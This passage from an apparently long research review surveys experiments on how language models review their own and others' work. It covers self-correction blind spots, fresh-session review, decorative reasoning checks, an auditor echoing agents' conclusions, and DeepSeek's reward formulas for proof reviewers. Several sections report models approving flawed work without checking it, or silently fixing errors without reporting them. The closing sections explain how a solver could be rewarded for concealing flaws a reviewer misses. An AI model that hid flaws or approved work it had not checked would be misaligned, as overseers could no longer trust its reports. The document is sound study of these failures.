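| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School maths, planted errors | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder maths, errors from other models' solutions | 20% | 50% | 62% |

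The percentages are average accuracies. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed and didn't use it.

The 64.5% figure isn't a false acceptance rate for self-review, because nobody asked the models to review anything. When the error was in its own turn, the model was continuing from an answer that could look finished, so it could simply stop, whereas it had to respond when the error was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of starting a new turn. Every item also contained an error, so a model that responded to "Wait" by objecting to everything would do well, and the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

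Tsui mainly attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on polished answers rarely sees anyone make a mistake and then fix it. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test questions were mostly mathematical, but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the training probably taught the model a habit of correcting mistakes rather than new mathematics.

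Tsui also recorded the internal activity of two small models at the end of the error in both conditions, and took the average difference as a measure of whose turn the model was processing. Shifting the activity towards the "user" side while the error was in Llama's own turn raised its accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

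### Noticing an error and reporting it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They then told the model to audit that reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result. In other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim to a user's message, a tool's output or a system message labelled as memory. A response counted as a success only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

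In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements raised the success rate significantly. Qwen2.5-72B identified 17% of wrong arithmetic claims in its own reasoning, but 70% when a copy appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53% to 93%. On puzzles about ordering five things, Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 93% when the copy came from the user. Each combination used only 30 problems, but many of the differences are too large to be chance.

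To test whether a copy helps simply by pointing to the suspicious claim, the researchers placed the copy inside Qwen's own reasoning, which raised its success rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral label raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, so part of the benefit came from marking the claim as a separate item, and much of the rest came from who seemed to be speaking. General warnings did little to help, and telling Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its success rate to 3%.

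The final answers barely changed. The models often recalculated the right value and carried on without mentioning the wrong one, so they could check the claim but didn't report the error. Chen and colleagues attribute this to "addressability", the ability to treat a claim as a separate object to name and reject. Whether a reviewer misses an error or silently corrects it makes little practical difference to someone reading the review, because the error is still in the solution. But the distinction suggests quoting each claim separately and asking for a verdict on it.

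These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose problems on which a model had already failed to correct the planted claim unprompted. They also tested only wrong claims, without error-free versions of the same problems for comparison, so it is unclear whether moving a claim to another speaker makes the model better at finding errors or just more likely to object.

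### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length mostly lack the blind spot that Tsui measured. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model retrained on long reasoning that includes corrections, did slightly better with errors in its own turn on both sets of harder maths questions. Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, have the blind spot only without it. Across the three sets of questions, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own turn without reasoning, 79% after "Wait", and 89% with reasoning.

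There are exceptions. A smaller DeepSeek model of the same kind still had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified the wrong claim every time, wherever it appeared. But Qwen3-30B, even with reasoning switched on, improved from 53% to 83% when a copy appeared as a memory.

The self-attribution results don't contradict this. A model may readily correct a planted error while it is still working on a problem, but grade its own work leniently after delivering it. The absence of a blind spot on Tsui's test is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model can review its own finished work without bias.

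### Review in a fresh session

The simplest remedy is to paste the finished work into a new conversation and ask for a review there. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared this with three other ways of reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean or with Korean text. Five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed every piece three times in each of the four ways.

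| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two middle columns and is low if either one is low. A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004). It beat a single review in the old session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The second comparison matters most to an ordinary user deciding whether to open a new conversation, and the experiment doesn't settle it.

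An earlier version of the paper reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that this result depended on the first of the three runs, in which the new-session reviews had an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session reviews because its records might not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the new session's lead would have been statistically significant.

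The second reviews in the old session were in Korean and the new-session reviews were in English, so they differed in language as well as context. The language difference could have favoured either side, because English may be the model's stronger language, but the program that matched reports to planted errors compared the reports with Korean descriptions of the errors.

A new session may help more in practice than it did here, because these errors were planted, and Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged mistakes they had made themselves. But a new session can also remove useful information, such as a requirement that appears only in the earlier conversation. Adding the original request didn't improve the reviews in Song's experiment, though the work being reviewed was fairly self-contained.

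*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second new session adds anything. With the same planted errors and a better matching program, one review found 53% of the errors. Adding the findings of a second, independent review raised this to 62%, but the number of reported problems that matched no planted error rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per piece of work. F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%, partly because the scoring penalises finding the same error twice. When these repeats were left out, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error still fell from about 34% to 24%.

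Song concludes that one round of review is best, reasoning that a reviewer asked to find more problems will invent some. That conclusion is too general. An extra round that finds another 9% of the errors may be worthwhile if someone can dismiss false alarms quickly, but it could do more harm than good if a system rejects work after any objection. Some of the reports that matched no planted mistake may also have been correct, since a model wrote the originals and the scoring counted only the five planted mistakes.

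Reviewers that could ask questions and read answers from another session reached an F1 of 30.3%, slightly better than a second independent review but worse than a single review. In a pilot, some reviewers began criticising the answers instead of the work. A reviewer that needs clarification should probably receive a short factual statement rather than a transcript of the discussion.

### What earlier reviews do to the next one

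Many systems send one item after another through the same conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects 12 models' yes-or-no judgements about code, online posts and nutrition. Each item appeared either in a new conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one in their direction by about five percentage points on average, and negative verdicts had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones.

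Reviewing and repairing an earlier item has a different effect. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models review one solution and carry out a repair, then placed that exchange before a request to review a different solution. This request was identical in every condition. For comparison, some conversations began with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

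The earlier repair made the reviewers more lenient. All three models rejected fewer correct solutions under all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange. The researchers also tested wrong solutions, to see whether the models had become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or were just rejecting fewer solutions overall. The table compares reviews after a repair with reviews in an empty conversation, for one wording of the request. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the two error rates.

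| Reviewer | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% | 8.9 → 8.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 7.8 → 7.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% | 10.0 → 8.7 |

Balanced accuracy rose for all three models because the drop in rejections of correct solutions was larger than the rise in approvals of wrong ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of Ministral's objections to correct solutions by hand and judged 41 of them simply wrong, so some leniency was an improvement. But an approval became no stronger as evidence that a solution was correct, and for two of the models it may have become slightly weaker. Someone who monitored only false alarms would think the reviewer had improved and would miss any weakening of its approvals as evidence.

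Temkit's result doesn't explain this leniency. If reviewers simply followed earlier verdicts, an exchange that had found an error should have made them stricter. Instead, such an exchange lowered Ministral's false rejection rate by 4 to 6 points more than an ordinary exchange did. The other two models, whose ordinary exchanges had mostly found no error, showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of exchange. The researchers don't identify a single cause.

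Reasoning reduced both Qwen models' false rejection rates to about 6%, and the earlier repair still lowered them by roughly the same proportion as before. But one Google Gemma model became slightly stricter after a repair. The researchers had excluded it and another Gemma model because their verdicts hardly responded to changes in the instructions. All the earlier exchanges concerned a different problem, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a reviewer repeatedly criticises and rechecks the same proof.

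### What a fresh context leaves

A fresh context removes the model's earlier turns, including their reasoning, verdicts and repairs. This protects against self-attribution bias, at least in the short tasks researchers have tested, and against drift from earlier reviews. The protection is incomplete if the pasted work still includes the solver's claim that everything is correct, because a reviewer may adopt another agent's stated conclusion.

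A new conversation also doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented each model with its own mistakes as though a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the mistakes. This is a hard test, because it includes only problems that the model had already got wrong and requires the right answer rather than just an objection. Stronger models would probably do better. Still, these rates are far below the 88% recovery rate in the main experiment for planted errors in school maths that seemed to be the user's.

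The remaining natural mistakes probably include many that the models lacked the knowledge to correct. A model that applies the false rule about subtracting inequalities will probably apply it again in a new conversation, so catching that error requires a different reviewer or a different kind of check.

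## Experiments on whether a written check does any checking

A reviewer can comment on every step of a solution without testing any of them. Suppose a solver is given 3(x − 4) = 18 and writes 3x − 4 = 18 as step 1, then x = 22/3 as step 2. Step 1 is wrong because the 3 must also multiply the 4.

A review that checks nothing might read: "Step 1 expands the bracket to get 3x − 4 = 18. Correct. Step 2 adds 4 to both sides and divides by 3. Correct." If step 1 had been 3x − 12 = 18, the reviewer would have quoted and approved that line instead. A review that recomputes the step might read: "3 times −4 is −12, so step 1 should be 3x − 12 = 18, which gives x = 10. With x = 22/3, the left side of the original equation, 3(x − 4) = 18, is 10, not 18."

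A review's verdict may not depend on the calculations written in it. A reviewer could write "3 times 4 is 12, so step 1 is correct" even though that result contradicts step 1. If step 1 had been right, this reviewer and one that used the calculation would both have approved it, perhaps in similar words. To tell them apart, researchers have to stop a check, alter its contents or remove a conclusion that the reviewer may be copying, and see whether the outcome changes.

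### How often a recheck changes anything

Reasoning models are convenient to study because they write out many checks while solving a problem. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four open models solve competition problems and used GPT-5 to label each line of their reasoning. Lines in which the model commented on its own reasoning counted as reflection, and these often made up a third or more of the total. GPT-5 then separated changes of strategy from rechecks, in which the model tests an earlier result by recalculating it, trying a case or comparing it with the problem's conditions.

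About 85–95% of the rechecks did not change the result. A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflections and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. By the expert's labels, 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after first reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and used another model to find every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the reflections between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models wrote 17–48% of their text after the first answer, and this extra text raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

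These figures are compatible with real checking, because most of the results were probably right. Suppose a model rechecks 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. If it checks perfectly, it confirms 900, or 90%. If it catches half of the errors, it confirms 950, and if it catches none, it confirms all 1,000. Passing a check is also useful evidence that a result is right, provided that a wrong result would probably have failed.

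To judge the checks, we need to know how many of the wrong results they confirmed. Long and colleagues told GPT-5 to put checks that missed a real error in the same category as checks that confirmed a correct result, so we can't get this number from their labels.

Kang and colleagues separated these cases. They measured how often two small models, which they had trained on long reasoning, followed a wrong answer with a right one at the next attempt. Llama-3.1-8B did so 5–6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 4–5% of the time. Otherwise, the models repeated the wrong answer or gave a different wrong one. Even if most of their confirmations were correct, these models rarely corrected a wrong answer.

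In some of those failed repairs, the model may have checked the step by recalculating it with the same false rule, which gives the same wrong line. Counting confirmations can't distinguish these cases from ones where the model confirmed the line without checking it.

### Stopping the checks

A more direct test is to remove the checks and see whether the answers get worse. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a first answer. This shortened the text by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so continuing after the first answer had been removing about a fifth of the model's errors.

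| Problem set | Errors when stopped at first answer | Errors when allowed to continue | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% |
| AMC (school competition) | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% |

Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the effort is poorly matched to difficulty. But on MATH-500, the easiest set, continued reflection cut the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. Although that is only about 15 of the 500 problems, and much of the extra text surely changed nothing, the drop would matter to someone who has to rely on the answers.

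The text after a first answer includes new attempts at the problem as well as checks, so this test removes more than checking. Long and colleagues intervened more narrowly. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, they inserted a sentence saying the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

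These losses are only a rough measure of how much the rechecks helped. The inserted sentence presents the result as correct even when it is wrong, so some of the loss may have come from false reassurance. On the other hand, the intervention didn't remove every recheck. The reasoning became only 11–13% shorter, and after a milder sentence, "No need to check", a model might resume with "Wait, but let me check".

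The researchers also tried suppressing only the rechecks that seemed unlikely to help. They collected about 10,000 past rechecks and labelled each by whether it had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, they looked up the 30 most similar ones and interrupted it only if more than 80% of those had corrected nothing. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, and the reasoning was 8–9% shorter. The accuracy differences are small enough to be chance, but the results suggest that many rechecks were unnecessary and that the type of calculation helps predict which ones.

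Training on text that contains checks can improve a model's first answers more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues trained models on correct solutions cut off at the first, second and so on up to the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflections for only 0.3. Including more examples in which a reflection had fixed an error didn't make the models better at fixing their own errors. This fits the earlier finding that models trained to judge answers also became better at solving problems.

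### Altering a check

Removing a check shows whether it helps on average, but shows little about whether a particular line of text influenced the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps by altering them. Suppose a model has solved the equation above correctly and then written "Check: 3(10 − 4) = 18". The researchers would add a small random number to the figures in that line, changing it to, for example, "3(11 − 4) = 20". They would then cut the reasoning off there, ask for the final result and see whether the model was less confident in its original answer of 10.

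They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small changes to the numbers in those steps too. Write p(c, s) for the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and s is the same for the step under test. The step's score is

½ ( |p(1,1) − p(1,0)| + |p(0,1) − p(0,0)| ).

The difference shows whether the answer needs this step when the earlier steps are intact, and whether a sound step can support the answer by itself when they are altered. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 in the intact version and from 0.70 to 0.30 in the altered one, the score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

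By this standard, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were explicit checks. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked for the answer again, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

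In one example, a smaller Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then wrote a check that repeated the derivation. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion.

A score that low shows that the answer didn't depend on the text of the check, but it doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong. The answer may already have been secure, since the model had derived it before the check and could probably simplify such an expression without any written steps. A careful reader of a sound derivation would also ignore a later line that had turned into nonsense.

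In another set of cases, the researchers corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer based on the corrupted steps. This is like the reviewer who writes that 3 times 4 is 12 and approves the wrong step anyway. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity on the words of the check towards the pattern typical of influential steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases, so the model was often able to use the check but had not done so. The researchers chose only cases in which the model had ignored a correct check, so the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are.

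The method can also miss real checks. It tests whether a model uses the words of a check when it answers, not whether the model did any checking when it wrote them. A model might compare two values internally, find that they agree and write "this checks out". Altering those words afterwards would not change the answer, even though the model had checked. Chen and colleagues found something similar when models recalculated a wrong value correctly without mentioning the error. The test also forces an immediate answer, so it can miss a check that would have led the model to try again. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe.

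### An auditor that relays conclusions

A reviewer who sees someone else's verdict can agree with it instead of checking. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated supply chain. Six agents, all language models, handled the steps from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. Each agent examined the documents it had and reported whether it had found a problem, what kind it was, which step it suspected and why. The agents never saw one another's reports.

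Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, equally often at each, and made a matching version of every case without the defect. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. An auditor, Qwen3-30B, read the agents' reports and the initial documentation and had to identify where the defect entered. Arslan ran the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and again with Claude Haiku 4.5.

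The experiment originally tested whether agents who share responsibility report fewer problems, and whether this effect grows as more companies take part. Arslan found no such growth. The findings about the auditor come from other analyses of the same data and from follow-up experiments, and the central finding was exploratory.

In one follow-up, Arslan told the auditor that there might or might not be a defect. The auditor made no false allegations in the 7,996 clean runs where every agent had stayed silent, but an auditor that never raises a defect on its own would produce the same result. If it also stayed silent whenever the agents missed a real defect, its approval would add nothing to theirs. The results for defective runs don't separate out those in which every agent was silent, so they don't show how often the auditor missed a defect that all the agents had missed.

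The auditor did much worse on clean runs in which an agent had raised a false alarm. It blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of these runs with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents. Its job here was close to meta-review, which is supposed to catch invented problems, but it had little evidence besides the reports.

The auditor also often accepted a false claim in its instructions. An earlier version of the prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, which was false for the clean runs. With that prompt, the auditor reported a defect in 62.3% of silent clean runs with GPT agents and 83.3% with Claude agents.

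The clearest evidence comes from defective runs. Arslan divided them by whether any agent had named the true origin of the defect and gave the auditor different versions of the same evidence. The table shows how often the auditor identified the right step.

| What the auditor read | GPT agents, true origin not named | GPT agents, true origin named | Claude agents, true origin not named | Claude agents, true origin named |
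|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' full reports | 4.1% | 70.5% | 8.7% | 80.6% |
| Same reports without the suspected step | 45.2% | 55.7% | 35.4% | 71.6% |
| Raw documents | 60.3% | 76.7% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

When none of the GPT agents had named the true origin, the auditor, working from their reports, found it in only 4.1% of runs. Guessing at random among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time, and always naming step 5, 31%. Yet the same auditor found the origin in 60.3% of these runs when it read the raw documents, so it was capable of the task. When it read the full reports, 94.4% of its answers in these runs were steps that an agent had suggested.

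For the middle row, Arslan deleted one clause from each report, "Suspected origin: step N", and left the agents' observations unchanged. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%, and the share of its answers that matched an agent's suggestion fell from 94.4% to 3.4%. The auditor was still less accurate than it was with the raw documents, so the suspected origins were only part of the problem.

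The result held up in several checks. Running both versions in random order gave almost the same gain. Some reports might have revealed the true origin in their free text, so Arslan also excluded those that named the step or the company responsible. This removed only four runs with the GPT agents and left their gain at 41 points, but it removed nearly a third of the runs with the Claude agents, whose gain fell from 27 to 20 points.

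Deleting the clause had a cost when the true origin was among the suggestions. Accuracy then fell from 70.5% to 55.7% with the GPT agents and from 80.6% to 71.6% with the Claude agents. Whether the deletion helps overall therefore depends on how reliable the agents are. If w is the share of runs in which no agent names the true origin, the average change with the GPT agents is

41.2w − 14.7(1 − w) percentage points.

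This is positive when w is above about 26%, so deleting the clause helps when the agents name the true origin in fewer than about 74% of runs. The GPT agents named it in about 40%. The Claude agents named it in 73%, just below their threshold of 75%, so deleting the clause should have had little effect with them. The auditor's overall accuracy with the Claude agents rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

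Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When none of the GPT agents had named the true origin in their reports, GPT-5 found it in 5.0% of runs with the misleading suggestions left in and 28.1% with them deleted. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13.5% to 52.5%. Sonnet was misled less often by the Claude agents' reports, finding the origin in 46.0% of runs with the suggestions and 76.5% without them.

Arslan repeated the experiment with the original auditor on a simulated software-delivery process and found larger gains, from 6.8% to 54.5% with GPT agents and from 11.5% to 72.6% with Claude agents. Deletion did no clear harm there when the suggestions were right, apparently because the reports contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the origin without being told.

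Both settings are simulations, and tracing a defect to its source is a different task from judging a proof. But a proof reviewer could similarly skip a check when the solver calls a lemma standard or an earlier reviewer has marked a step correct. The experiment also suggests testing a single approval by deleting such claims and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

### Adjudicators who read other models' reviews

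In academic peer review, the person who makes the final decision usually relies on the reviewers' reports. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI adjudicators read other AI models' reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they received the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

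In a study of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had those same reviews when they made their decisions. An adjudicator who followed the human reviews would often match the conference, even if the conference was wrong. The figures therefore show that the adjudicators' decisions depended on which reviews they read, but not that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

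Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* that a single model's scores for papers agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did. Eight models from different families together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. All eight reviews combined still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

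The last figure gives the models no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed, and human reviewers can be wrong too. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, however, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison at a cardiology journal, where two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written. These results can be consistent with the earlier figure, since eight reviews may each be excellent and still overlook the same flaw. Editors also can't tell from a review's text whether the reviewer would have objected if the paper had been wrong.

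When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human assessments, according to Newsroom America. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues found that the shared errors persisted through the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision. They also tested six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviewers had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Using different model families, as Han recommends for shared blind spots, may therefore help less than the number of families suggests.

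## Training models to review proofs, including their own

Most of the experiments so far changed what an already trained model read or how researchers asked it for a review. Developers can also train a model to review better. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many reviews, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of review more likely. The formula matters a great deal because it can easily reward the right verdict without rewarding the checking that should lead to it.

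### Matching the experts' scores

The DeepSeek project from November 2025 is a good example because Shao and colleagues published their reward formulas. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scored 0. A solver that cited a paper for a result still had to prove the result.

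The reviewer read a problem and a proof, described any problems it found and gave a score of its own. If the experts' score was s and the reviewer's was s′, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

A reviewer that gave a proof a score of 1 therefore earned 0.5 if the experts had scored it 0.5, and nothing if they had scored it 0. Reviews that did not follow the required format also earned nothing.

This formula ignores everything in the review except the score. Suppose the experts gave 0 to the earlier proof that subtracts one inequality from another, and two reviews also give it 0. One review gives a counterexample. The other says the proof "never defines A", although the problem statement defines it. Both reviews earn the full reward, so training encourages both. A reviewer could learn to recognise weak proofs by their general appearance and then make up a reason for rejecting them.

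### Training a meta-reviewer

Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a second model. Experts scored a sample of reviews 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems each review reported were real and justified the score it gave the proof. The researchers trained a meta-reviewer to reproduce the experts' scores, then multiplied the original reward by the meta-reviewer's score. The review with the invented complaint now gets no reward if the meta-reviewer identifies the complaint as false.

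On proofs held back from training, the meta-reviewer's average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-reviewer had also supplied part of the training reward, so this increase mainly shows that training improved what it rewarded. The explanations got better by the meta-reviewer's standard, but the accuracy of the reviewer's scores stayed the same, so there is no sign that its approval became better evidence that a proof was correct.

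Meta-review also does less for approvals than for rejections, because it mainly tests reported problems and an approval may report none. A reviewer that approves a sound proof without checking it can still give the right score, and it loses no marks for false complaints. Approving every proof would be a poor strategy, though, because it gets no marks on proofs that score 0. Training therefore encourages verdicts that depend on the proof, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer checked the proof before any particular approval.

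Kong and colleagues used meta-review in a similar way to train a reviewer for university-level proofs, but their meta-reviewer compared the reviewer's explanations with experts' analyses, using the same model that does this in their benchmark. It did not have to decide for itself whether a complaint was justified, so any blind spots it shared with the reviewer were less of a risk. But this method needs an expert analysis for every training proof, and they had only about 2,000.

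### Rewarding a solver for admitting flaws

DeepSeek then used the reviewer to train a solver. At first, the solver's reward was simply the score that the reviewer gave its proof. But the solver tended to approve its own flawed proofs, as the first section described, so the researchers rewarded the self-evaluation too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation score.

The proof score is the reviewer's score s. The self-evaluation score is the product of 1 − |s′ − s| and the meta-reviewer's score for the written evaluation, where s′ is now the score the solver gives its own proof. The table shows the total reward if the format is right and the meta-reviewer gives the evaluation full marks.

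| Reviewer's score for the proof | Solver gives itself 1 | Solver gives itself 0.5 | Solver gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A solver with a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if it says so and 0 if it claims success. With a proof that scores 0.5, an accurate self-evaluation earns 0.62 and an overclaim earns at most 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation earns 1, so the solver does much better by fixing its proof than by reporting the flaws. Shao and colleagues wanted the solver to find and repair as many flaws as possible before it answered, and these rewards encourage that.

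The formula rewards the solver for claiming a score of 1 for its own proof even at fairly low confidence. Suppose the solver thinks the reviewer will give the proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the meta-reviewer will give every version of the evaluation the same mark. Claiming 1 earns an expected bonus of 0.24p, claiming 0 earns 0.24(1 − p), and claiming 0.5 earns 0.12 whatever p is, so claiming 1 is best whenever p is above 0.5. If the formula used the squared difference between the scores instead, claiming 1 would be best only when p was above 0.75. DeepSeek's prompt tells the solver to give itself 1 only if it can find no problem, which is a stricter standard than the one set by the part of the reward that depends on the score.

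The second, more serious consequence is that a solver can earn more by hiding a flaw the reviewer misses, because the reward depends on the reviewer's score. Suppose the reviewer misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1. A solver that knows about the flaw and honestly gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1. A solver may rarely know about a flaw that the reviewer misses, but when it does, training would discourage it from saying so.

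### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the reviewer needed new training examples. Having experts label them all would have been slow, so Shao and colleagues developed an automatic rule. They generated several independent reviews of each new proof. Whenever a review reported a problem, they ran several meta-reviews of it and treated the review as valid if most of them confirmed its findings. They then looked at the reviews that gave the lowest score:

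- If enough of these were valid, the proof received that lowest score.
- If none of the reviews had reported a legitimate problem, the proof received a 1.
- In any other case, they discarded the proof or sent it to experts.

Suppose a proof has 16 reviews, and the rule requires two valid reviews to label it 0. Thirteen reviews find no errors and three give the proof 0. If the meta-reviews confirm two of those three, the proof is labeled 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is sent to an expert or dropped from the training set.

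The rule can teach the reviewer to catch errors that it finds only occasionally. If each review independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of the 16 reviews finds it is about 81%. But if no review can find a flaw, the proof always gets a label of 1. Training then rewards the next reviewer for approving the proof, which may reinforce the tendency to miss such flaws.

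The automatic rule replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks, but they give no error rate. The most useful figure would be how often experts found a flaw in proofs that the rule had labelled 1.

### Which results are independent of the models

In each round of training, the researchers trained the reviewer first and then trained a copy of it as the solver. In the hardest tests, the final solver wrote and reviewed all the proofs, so it was reviewing its own work. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and chose eight reviews of each, preferring reviews that had found problems. For each pairing of a proof with one of its reviews, it wrote a new proof. It continued for up to 16 rounds of revision, or until one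 proof passed all 64 reviews.

| Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|
| Review quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | DeepSeek's meta-reviewer |
| Better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's final reviewer |
| Better proofs after repeated self-review on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | DeepSeek's final reviewer |
| 5 of 6 problems solved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts |
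| 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | Experts |
| 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam | Experts |

The experts' grades are independent of the models, and they are impressive. The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The comparisons in the first three rows are weaker evidence. In the third, for example, the solver wrote 32 proofs of each problem and picked the best by its own scores. The final reviewer rated those picks well above the average proof. But training had rewarded the solver for predicting a reviewer's scores, so we should expect the two to agree somewhat even when both are wrong.

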